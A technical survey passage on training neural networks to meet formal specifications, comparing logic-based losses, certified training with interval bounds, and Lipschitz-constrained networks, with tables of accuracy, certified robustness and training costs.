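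Flinkow and colleagues search within boxes, which have fixed lower and upper limits for each input. The permitted height depends on how far the drone has flown, so a box can't exactly represent "close to the line". Their printed definitions measure the height against the horizontal position of one recorded state and leave the drone's own horizontal position unrestricted. Around a recorded state at x = 20, the "close" box therefore includes the point x = 1, y = −20, which is 19 m below the line. A network that obeys the rule there may have to steer badly, so some of the accuracy lost in training may come from the boxes rather than from the rules the engineers intended.

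As printed, the diving rule applies only if the forward velocity is at most −0.3, but the listed range for that velocity is 0.97 to 3.49, so no input would qualify. The limit would fit the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

### Accuracy lost and rules satisfied

Flinkow and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The rule, a form of local robustness, was that no output may change by more than 0.05 if no pixel changes by more than 0.3. DL2 lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96% and raised the share of attacked images that met the rule from 0.49% to 92.38%. A fuzzy logic reached almost the same share, 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%. These figures slightly overstate performance because they come from whichever of the last ten passes through the training data had the best test results.

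They trained a separate network for each rule. The error below is the root-mean-square difference from the recorded outputs, in units of 0.0001. The last three columns give the share of attacked test states at which the network still met the rule. The fuzzy figures for the on-course rule come from Gödel logic.

| Rule | Error, plain | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy | Rule met, plain | Rule met, DL2 | Rule met, fuzzy |
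|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above | 3.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
| On course | 3.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 0% | 95.31% | 82.81% |
| Diving | 3.6 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% |
| Smoothness | 3.6 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% |

The error roughly doubled for the easiest rule and grew five- or sixfold for smoothness. The outputs span only 0.012, so the plain network's error is 3% of that range and the smooth networks' error is 15% to 18%.

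None of these rates proves that a network obeys a rule, because an attack that finds no violation may have missed one elsewhere in the box. Random testing is weaker still, since the plain network met the far-above rule at 96.88% of randomly sampled inputs but at only 34.38% of attacked ones. The test set also appears small. Every drone rate is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test states, so 98.44% would mean a single failure.

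The choice of fuzzy logic made little difference to the on-course rule. Three of the four logics that Flinkow and colleagues tried gave 82.81%, and the fourth gave 85.94%. The rule requires that an output be not too low and not too high. An output can't be both too low and too high, so at least one of these conditions is always fully true. All four versions of "and" then return the truth value of the other condition.

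### What the search costs

The finished network is the same size as a plainly trained one, so it runs at the same speed, but training takes more computation. If every restart runs to the end, the drone search, with 50 steps and 80 restarts, takes 50 × 80 = 4,000 gradient passes for each batch of data, compared with one in plain training. The MNIST search, with 20 steps and 30 restarts, takes 600.

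The real slowdown is probably much smaller, because a graphics processor can run many restarts in parallel. All the experiments together took 26 hours and 37 minutes, but Flinkow and colleagues do not time the plain networks separately, so we can't calculate the overhead from this total. Training with proven interval bounds does not need this search.

### Why no logic has every desired property

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" on the real numbers can have three desirable properties at once. Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as A. Associativity means that the grouping of conditions doesn't matter. Shadow-lifting means that an improvement in either condition always improves the whole, so each condition always affects training.

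If "and" is associative and idempotent, it cannot also be strictly increasing in both arguments. Let m(a, b) be the value of "A and B", where a and b are the values of A and B. Associativity and idempotence give m(a, m(a, b)) = m(m(a, a), b) = m(a, b). If m strictly increases in its second argument, two different second arguments cannot give the same value, so m(a, b) must equal b. Then m does not depend on a, and improving A has no effect.

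Each logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. Gödel's minimum depends only on the worst condition. DL2's sum is not idempotent, so writing a condition twice doubles its penalty. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their version of Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check seven logics for such properties and found that none had all the desired ones. They also corrected errors in the earlier literature.

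Quantitative linear logic gives up exact idempotence but limits the damage. A comparison t ≤ t′ becomes the signed difference t − t′, which is negative if the comparison holds with room to spare. "And" becomes

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

a smooth approximation of the larger violation. Repeating a condition adds only (log 2)/p, which shrinks as the setting p grows. The signed difference also helps the search. At x = −0.3 in the example above, 0.5 − f(x) is −0.2 and rises to the left, so the search moves towards the violation.

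The smoothing can also produce a positive loss when the rule holds. With p = 5, an output of 0.187 satisfies the on-course rule but gives a loss of −0.003 + 0.139 = 0.136. To make this loss negative, the engineers would have to raise p above 230 or rescale the output.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, give intermediate loss values a meaning. They object that DL2's theorem concerns a loss of exactly zero, which training does not reach in practice. In their logic, e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the formula is provable, so any reduction in the loss means the formula is satisfied to a greater degree. But their theorem covers a formula only at one given input, not "for all x" over a continuous region, which is what a verifier has to prove.

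### Checking the trained networks with a verifier

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small image classifiers with several logics and then ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on a sample of the test images. The first rule in the table requires the correct digit to keep the highest score if no pixel changes by more than 0.2. The second, for the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, requires that no garment score higher as footwear than as a garment, and no footwear score higher as a garment than as footwear, if no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The figures are averages over five training runs.

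| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Plain | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Digits | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits | Quantitative linear | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing | Plain | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
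| Clothing | Quantitative linear | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

The Gödel network survived 94.7% of attacks, but Marabou proved the rule for none of the images and left almost none undecided, so nearly all of them had counterexamples. The attacks missed most of these because they used the same logic as the training. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with a loss from quantitative linear logic, the survival rate fell to 0.3%. If DL2 and fuzzy penalties also guided the attacks on the drone, its satisfaction rates may be far too high.

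The signed difference alone cannot explain the new logic's advantage, because STL uses it too. On a digit rule with a single comparison, and so no "and" or "or", both logics reached 93.4% proved, against 24.2% for DL2. But on the two rules in the table, STL reached 0.0% for digits and 25.8% for clothing, both lower than DL2. On a rule that forbids a classifier of dice photographs from reporting two opposite faces at once, the best settings of STL and the new logic reached 82.4% and 82.9%. Flinkow and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the range of loss values from that of the smooth "and" and "or". The results also vary widely between runs, and the 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 points.

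Verification took 8 days and 19 hours, even though the networks were deliberately tiny. That is more than twice as long as all the training runs together, which took 3 days and 17 hours with searches of only 40 to 90 passes per batch.

### One specification for training and proof

An engineer who writes the penalty and the verifier's query by hand may encode two different rules, for example by reversing a table or entering a wrong velocity limit in one of them. Vehicle, a specification language, addresses this by compiling a single written rule into a training loss, a query for a verifier and code for an interactive theorem prover. It checks that the formula is well formed, but it can't detect a wrong limit that has the right data type.

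Kessler and colleagues formalised the drone problem in Vehicle and in CORA, a tool that computes which states a system can reach. They concluded that property-based training improved the controllers' performance and robustness, but that the methods were "limited in scope and usefulness".

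## Image classifiers trained to be provable: what the proof costs in time and accuracy

Certified training uses proven bounds that cover the whole region instead of searching for violations. This section returns to local robustness because researchers have measured the added time and lost accuracy most carefully for that property, on the same few sets of photographs.

CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32-pixel colour images in ten classes. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64-pixel images in 200 classes, and ImageNet64 has images of the same size in 1,000 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer.

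### The certified loss

A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin over a wrong class is the correct class's score minus that class's score. The network is robust at an image if every margin stays positive throughout the box of allowed changes. Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound on each margin. Before computing this bound, it merges the subtraction into the last layer's weights, as De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Bounding the two scores separately would give a looser bound, since both depend on the same neurons.

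The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + the sum of e^(−margin) over the wrong classes). Suppose there are three classes and the margins are as follows:

| Margins taken from | Over the first wrong class | Over the second wrong class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 3 | 4 | 0.07 |
| The worst image an attack found | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Interval lower bounds | −1 | 2 | 1.35 |

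The true worst-case loss lies between 0.35 and 1.35. Adversarial training, which trains on the images that attacks find, reduces the lower figure, while certified training reduces the upper one. If the upper figure falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every margin is positive and the training step has proved robustness for that image.

Training can't start with the full box, because intervals widen quickly in an untrained network. A neuron that adds up 512 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05 has an interval 512 × 0.05 = 25.6 times as wide as those of its inputs, and the next layer widens it again. Developers therefore train for a few epochs (passes through the training data) on the ordinary loss, then enlarge the box from zero to its final size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes a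 schedule in which the box's radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of this enlargement phase and linearly after that. The loss can also shift gradually from the ordinary one to the certified one. The first version of the method enlarged the box over hundreds of epochs. Better starting weights and an extra penalty on wide intervals have since shortened this to about 80.

The function from the introduction, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], shows what kind of weights training has to find. Its interval bound was [−1, 2], although its true range is [0, 1]. The network 1 − ReLU(−x) computes the same function on [−1, 1]. Here ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so the interval bound is also [0, 1]. This bound is exact because only one neuron depends on x, so there is no cancellation between neurons, which interval bounds would ignore.

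### Mixing bounds with attacks

Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but inaccurate. Most newer methods therefore combine the bounds with an attack:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. With equal weights, the example gives (0.35 + 1.35)/2 = 0.85.
- CC-IBP averages the margins first. Equal weights give margins of 0 and 2.5, and a loss of 0.73.
- SABR computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point the attack found.

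De Palma's MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 are trained with a weight on the bounds of only 0.004 at radius 2/255, and 0.5 at radius 8/255. None of these losses is an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier has to prove that after training.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher network that has already had adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network so that the values in its last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the new network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the original images.

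### Training and proof time

A pass here means one run forward and one run backward through the network. Plain training takes one pass per training step. Training with interval bounds takes about two, because each layer processes both the centre and the width of the box. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. CC-IBP with a one-step attack takes about four: one for the attack, one at the attacked image and two for the bounds. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-IBP uses eight attack steps and takes about eleven passes.

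De Palma measured these times on a single graphics processor. The proof times are estimates for the whole test set, based on the first 500 images with a limit of ten minutes per image. The CC-Dist training times here include training the teacher.

| Benchmark | Adversarial training | CC-IBP training | CC-Dist training | CC-IBP proofs | CC-Dist proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5.1 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
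| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 9.6 hours | 15 hours | 25 hours | 45 hours | 77 hours |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 30 hours | 86 hours | 120 hours | 216 hours | 336 hours |

Much of the difference in training time between adversarial and certified training comes from the number of epochs. On ImageNet64, for example, adversarial training ran for 30 epochs and certified training for 80. An epoch took 61 minutes with adversarial training and 64 minutes with CC-IBP, although CC-IBP used one attack step instead of ten. Computing the bounds must therefore take considerably longer than the two passes in the count.

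De Palma does not time plain training. If plain training takes one eleventh as long per epoch as ten-step adversarial training, CC-IBP's overhead per epoch is a factor of 9 to 15.

The finished classifier runs at normal speed, but its proofs cover only the test images. Each new image needs its own proof, and De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to produce one in real time. Certified accuracy estimates how often such a proof would succeed on images similar to the test set.

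### Accuracy lost

Comparing De Palma's teachers with the certified networks trained from them, which have the same architecture, gives the clearest measure of the trade-off. "Survived attack" is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

| Benchmark | Training | Standard accuracy | Survived attack | Certified accuracy |
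|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
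| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Training for provability lowers standard accuracy by 3 to 23 points here, and the drop on CIFAR-10 is much larger at the larger radius. Adversarial training has already lowered accuracy somewhat, since the best plain networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks may well be robust on most of the images on which the attacks failed. Their low certified accuracy means only that the verifier could not prove this robustness within the time limit.

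Kaulen and colleagues compared four methods after tuning each with the same search, which used 300 training runs per benchmark. They list two configurations for each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. IBP trains on interval bounds, with or without some ordinary loss, and CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds for the final layers. Search time is relative to IBP's on the same benchmark and is a fair guide to relative training time.

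| Benchmark | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Search time | Average proof time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 1 | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 3.3 | 27 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 2.4 | 52 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 2.5 | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | 1 | 14 s |
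| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% | 2.9 | 9 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% | 1.9 | 16 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% | 2.1 | 12 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.12% | 21.60% | 1 | 16 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 30.82% | 22.20% | 2.1 | 15 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 40.61% | 28.86% | 2.0 | 46 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% | 2.1 | 37 s |

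At small radii, adding adversarial attacks to training raises both standard and certified accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points over interval bound propagation (IBP) alone, but the proofs take two to seven times as long. At a radius of 8/255, the extra computation raises standard accuracy somewhat but does not raise certified accuracy.

Progress at that radius has been slow. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) reports that the best certified accuracy in 2018 was 32.04%, with a standard accuracy of 49.49%. In 2026, AD-CERT reached 35.84% and 53.69%, a gain of about four points on each measure in eight years. SortNet, a network with bounded sensitivity, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%, so the standard ReLU design may be partly responsible for the slow progress.

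AD-CERT also has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (65.08%), with a standard accuracy of 79.21%. On TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy is 28.19%, lower than the older MTL-IBP achieved after the search by Kaulen and colleagues.

### Tuning and random seeds

Small differences between methods may reflect tuning. SABR's original publication reported 20.46% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and the search raised this by 8.4 points without changing the method. According to De Palma, three earlier methods each improved certified accuracy on that benchmark by 0.33 to 2.59 points when they were introduced.

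Developers also commonly use the test images to choose their settings, and Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice in their main comparison. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Published figures, including those in the tables above, are therefore somewhat too high.

Results can also change when another group retrains a model. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own software and certified 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while De Palma reported 64.60% for the full test set. They kept the most important settings the same and identify the teacher as the main remaining difference, but say more tuning might narrow the gap.

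The random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, can matter far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports on ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A verifier then checked each network's robustness on 100 test images, within a radius of 0.007 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. It proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, that standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

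Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements are unconvincing, since the largest gain in the eleven papers they surveyed was 9.85 points. But they trained their own networks with a plain loss, which does not penalize loose bounds, so it is not surprising that tightness varies from run to run. Results vary much less with certified training, which controls the bounds directly. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected configurations with three seeds each and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for CC-IBP and CC-Dist, from six runs each, extend at most 0.5 points either side of the mean certified accuracy. Even this variation is larger than some of the differences between methods at 8/255.

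### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Methods that train on interval bounds have generally done better than those that train on linear relaxations, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in use. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because one would expect tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst-case loss, to train better networks.

One proposed cause is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Melis and colleagues attribute this explanation to Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations add discontinuities. For a single neuron, a linear relaxation bounds ReLU(z) from below by either 0 or z. A common rule is to use z if the neuron's interval extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. If z lies in [−1, 0.99], the neuron's lower bound is therefore 0. If a small change in the weights moves the interval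 to [−1, 1.01], the lower bound drops to −1. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. Linear bounds do better than interval bounds once several neurons depend on the same input, but the jumps are still present during gradient descent.

Mao and colleagues, also cited by Melis and colleagues, propose a second cause. They measured how closely a network's interval bounds match its true output range, and found that training on intervals improves the match while other methods do not. In the earlier example, interval training rewards changing ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) to 1 − ReLU(−x). Training with a tighter relaxation does not reward this change, because the relaxation already gives the exact range for the first network. The tighter relaxation's advantage on this two-neuron example may not last through seven layers, where small errors accumulate.

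The explanations are compatible. De Palma cites work by Balauca and colleagues in which smoothing the loss lets training with tight relaxations succeed. This suggests that difficult optimisation is at least part of the cause.

The paradox also depends on the radius. In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 was about 5 points higher than IBP's, and its standard accuracy was 7 points higher. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was slightly lower than IBP's. CROWN-IBP can shift from linear bounds to intervals during training, and the settings selected by the search kept substantial weight on the linear bounds at 2/255 but dropped them almost entirely at 8/255. Wider boxes leave more neurons that can be either active or inactive, and a relaxation has to choose a line for each of them.

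### What interval bounds can prove in principle

Baader and colleagues proved that accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within δ on every box in that set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the network's bounds contain [l + δ, u − δ] and lie within [l − δ, u + δ].

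The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices. It builds each slice from "bumps", small networks that output 1 on one box of a grid and fall to 0 just outside it. Every slice clips its output, so the error in its interval bounds is at most the height of the slice. At most four slices contribute to the error, two for the lower bound and two for the upper, because all the others are either fully on or fully off.

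This is an existence proof, and the construction is impractical for images. A bump for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, needs 18,431 ReLUs. Even with two grid values for each colour, there are 3^3072 possible boxes, and the construction may need a bump for many of them. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions and proved that no efficient general construction exists.

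In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The region around the middle point belongs to one class, and the regions around the outer two belong to another. Each region extends a distance of 1 from its point, so neighbouring regions touch at −1 and 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any shape lets interval bounds prove the right class on every interval inside these regions.

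A classifier that is correct on all three regions is easy to write down:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x| and is positive only between −1 and 1. On [−0.9, 0.9] its true minimum is 0.1, but the interval lower bound is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. Intervals prove that g is positive on [−r, r] only if r is below 0.5. A steeper network makes the same decision at every input:

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(10x − 9) − ReLU(−10x − 9).

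On [−0.9, 0.9] both ReLUs are inactive, so the interval bound is exactly 1. Interval bounds now prove the class on [−r, r] for every r below 0.95. Replacing 10 and 9 with 100 and 99 raises that limit to 0.995, but no finite slope makes the proof work for every r below 1.

Both theorems can hold because Baader and colleagues allow an error of δ. A continuous classifier that changes sign at 1 must equal 0 there, so its minimum on [−r, r] shrinks towards 0 as r approaches 1. Once the minimum is smaller than δ, the bounds may not prove the sign. If there is a gap between the regions, the classifier can stay a fixed distance from 0 on all of them, and intervals can then verify a network with a small enough δ on every region.

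Network depth also affects what intervals can prove. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and a radius α of at most 1. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, intervals cannot prove the right class around all of them for any network with a single hidden layer. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are already too many, although the regions around them are 1 unit apart. A theorem by Baader and colleagues shows that intervals can prove the right class around these points for a deeper network.

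Mirman and colleagues use their result to explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but the explanation holds only if the required regions touch. When images of different classes are more than twice the radius apart, a suitable network exists, and the difficulty is finding it and making it work on new images. Wang's result fits that difficulty better, though it concerns the worst case.

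### Other specifications

The certified loss can use any box of inputs and any condition with computable bounds, and researchers also train controllers this way. The bounds suit some conditions better than others. Robust classification requires every margin to be positive, and a verifier can check the margins one at a time. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires only that at least one of four advisories score higher than "clear of conflict". Different advisories may do so in different parts of the region. Then no single margin is positive throughout, and the loss stays high even though the network satisfies the property. Abstraction-refinement-guided training solves this for ACAS Xu by splitting the region into smaller boxes, but splitting is impractical for images.

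Properties that compare two inputs need a different kind of bound. For example, the function f(x) = x never decreases, but if x and x′ both range over [0, 1] with x ≤ x′, interval bounds put f(x′) − f(x) in [−1, 1], because they don't take x ≤ x′ into account. Training can fix this only by making f constant. Bounds on the slope of f would prove that f never decreases, since the slope is 1 everywhere.

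Kaulen, De Palma, Melis and their colleagues studied only image changes that shift each colour value by at most a fixed amount. Their figures don't show how certified training would affect training time or accuracy for a rule about a controller or a database. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other kinds of perturbation, and De Palma expects further difficulties with other data, such as text. A fair comparison would need the same kind of evidence for controller and database rules: tuned networks with and without the guarantee, each trained with several seeds.

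## Guarantees that compare two inputs: bounded sensitivity and individual fairness

Bounded sensitivity, global robustness and individual fairness all compare two inputs that can both vary, so only a pair of inputs can violate them.

### Two copies of one network

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty by two sets. Whenever several inputs together belong to the first set, they and their outputs must together belong to the second. The guarantees in this section use two inputs.

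Most verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a condition on one run of the network. Boetius and Leue therefore build a larger network from three parts. A small generator turns a box of free numbers into the inputs to compare. Identical copies of the original network process these inputs, and a small checker then computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the rule holds. The weights of the generator and the checker follow from the rule, so neither needs training. An ordinary verifier can then try to prove that the number is never negative.

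For example, suppose the classifier g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, must give outputs that differ by at most 0.15 whenever two inputs in [−2, 2] differ by at most 0.1. The generator takes any x in [−2, 2] and any shift t in [−0.1, 0.1], and passes on x and x + t, with x + t clipped to [−2, 2]. Two copies of g compute the outputs y and y′, and the checker computes 0.15 − |y − y′|. The outputs never differ by more than 0.1, so this value is never negative and the rule holds.

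The combined network has twice as many neurons, so the worst-case number of activation patterns rises from 2^N to 2^(2N). Simple bounds also become less useful. Interval bounds put each copy's output in [−3, 1], which allows a difference of up to 4 between the outputs, because they don't account for both copies receiving nearly the same input.

### Lipschitz bounds

A network f has a Lipschitz bound L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

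‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Here ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than the largest change in any single coordinate. If the sign of f(x) decides the class, no change to x shorter than |f(x)|/L can alter it. Once L is known, proving robustness for a new input takes one run of the network and one division. A system could do this while running, whereas branch and bound is too slow for that on images.

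The easiest way to find L is to multiply the bounds of the layers. The bound for a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the bound for ReLU is 1. The first layer of g turns a change of t in the input into (t, −t), which has length √2|t|, so its norm is √2. The output layer, with weights −1 and −1, also has norm √2. The product is 2, although the slope of g is never steeper than 1. At x = 0.4 the score is 0.6, so this bound proves that the class stays the same for changes below 0.3, which is half the true limit.

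The product is too large because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The output layer lengthens a change by √2 only if both hidden neurons change by the same amount in the same direction, but their inputs always move in opposite directions. These errors multiply with depth, so if each layer's bound were 1.4 times too large, the bound for ten layers would be about 29 times too large.

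Replacing the two ReLUs with an absolute value avoids the error. The same function g then needs one weight of 1 and one of −1, and the product is exactly 1.

### Networks built to have L = 1

1-Lipschitz networks extend this idea to many neurons. They use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as rotations do, and activation functions with a bound of 1. The product of the layers' bounds is then 1 at any depth, which makes the network's bound a hard constraint.

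Training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes the matrices non-orthogonal. Earlier methods recomputed orthogonal matrices from unconstrained weights, which is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation computed from the gradient, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The network applies absolute values to some of its neurons and combines neighbouring pixels by shifting part of the data one position sideways, up or down. It uses shifts because of a theorem that a single-channel convolution with edges that wrap around preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

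The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network, and with LiResNet, which is trained with a penalty on an estimate of its Lipschitz bound instead of being built from layers with L = 1. ImageNet here is the full-size version of the photographs in ImageNet64. The radii are Euclidean distances, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark and radius | Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
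|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
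| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, the billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, and BRONet, with less than a tenth of the parameters, took 10.5. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet needs complex numbers at higher precision. Hu and colleagues do not time an ordinary network, so their figures do not show how much training time the guarantee adds.

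The loss of accuracy is clearer. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers with under 100 million parameters exceed 80% accuracy, more than 20 points above the constrained network with 2 billion parameters. On CIFAR-10 the gap is only a few points if the network also trains on synthetic images. Without them, the larger network was more accurate but had lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (43.3% compared with 45.9%). Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

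These radii are not directly comparable with the 2/255 of certified training, because they limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, while 2/255 limits the change in each colour value. If all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 2/255 × √3072, or about 111/255. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius at least that large to cover the whole 2/255 box. LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% of images at 108/255, even with synthetic data, while the best certified training proves about 65% for the box. The Euclidean guarantee also covers changes outside the box, such as a change of 36/255 in a single colour value.

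The proof also assumes that the matrices are exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt approximates each rotation, so small errors build up. To correct them, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Rounding errors remain, which most proofs about real numbers don't account for.

### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

Only a constant classifier can satisfy the obvious global version of local robustness, which requires that no small change to any input alter the answer. If two inputs belong to different classes, we can move from one to the other in steps smaller than the permitted change. The answer has to switch at some step, and the inputs before and after that step form a counterexample. For g with a permitted change of 0.1, the inputs 0.95 and 1.05 are such a pair.

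One fix is to limit how much the scores may change instead of forbidding a change of class. Another is to let the classifier abstain, and to require the same class for two nearby inputs only when it answers on both. If the classifier based on g abstains whenever |g(x)| ≤ 0.05, the remaining positive and negative regions are more than 0.1 apart. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies this definition, so one has to report how often a classifier answers.

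*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) limits the guarantee to inputs whose confidence, the highest class score minus the second highest, reaches a threshold. For g, with the score itself as the confidence, any threshold above 0.1 is enough. A Lipschitz bound gives a valid threshold immediately, but the loose bound of 2 would give 0.2. The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest valid threshold.

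VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as an optimisation problem, with a binary variable for each ReLU that may be active or inactive. The solver searches for the most confident input whose class a permitted change can flip. To speed up the search, VHAGaR adds known relations between the copies, such as the fact that brightening an image cannot lower any pixel value. It also runs attacks from many starting images to find confident inputs whose class can be flipped. If the solver runs out of time, it returns lower and upper bounds on the confidence threshold.

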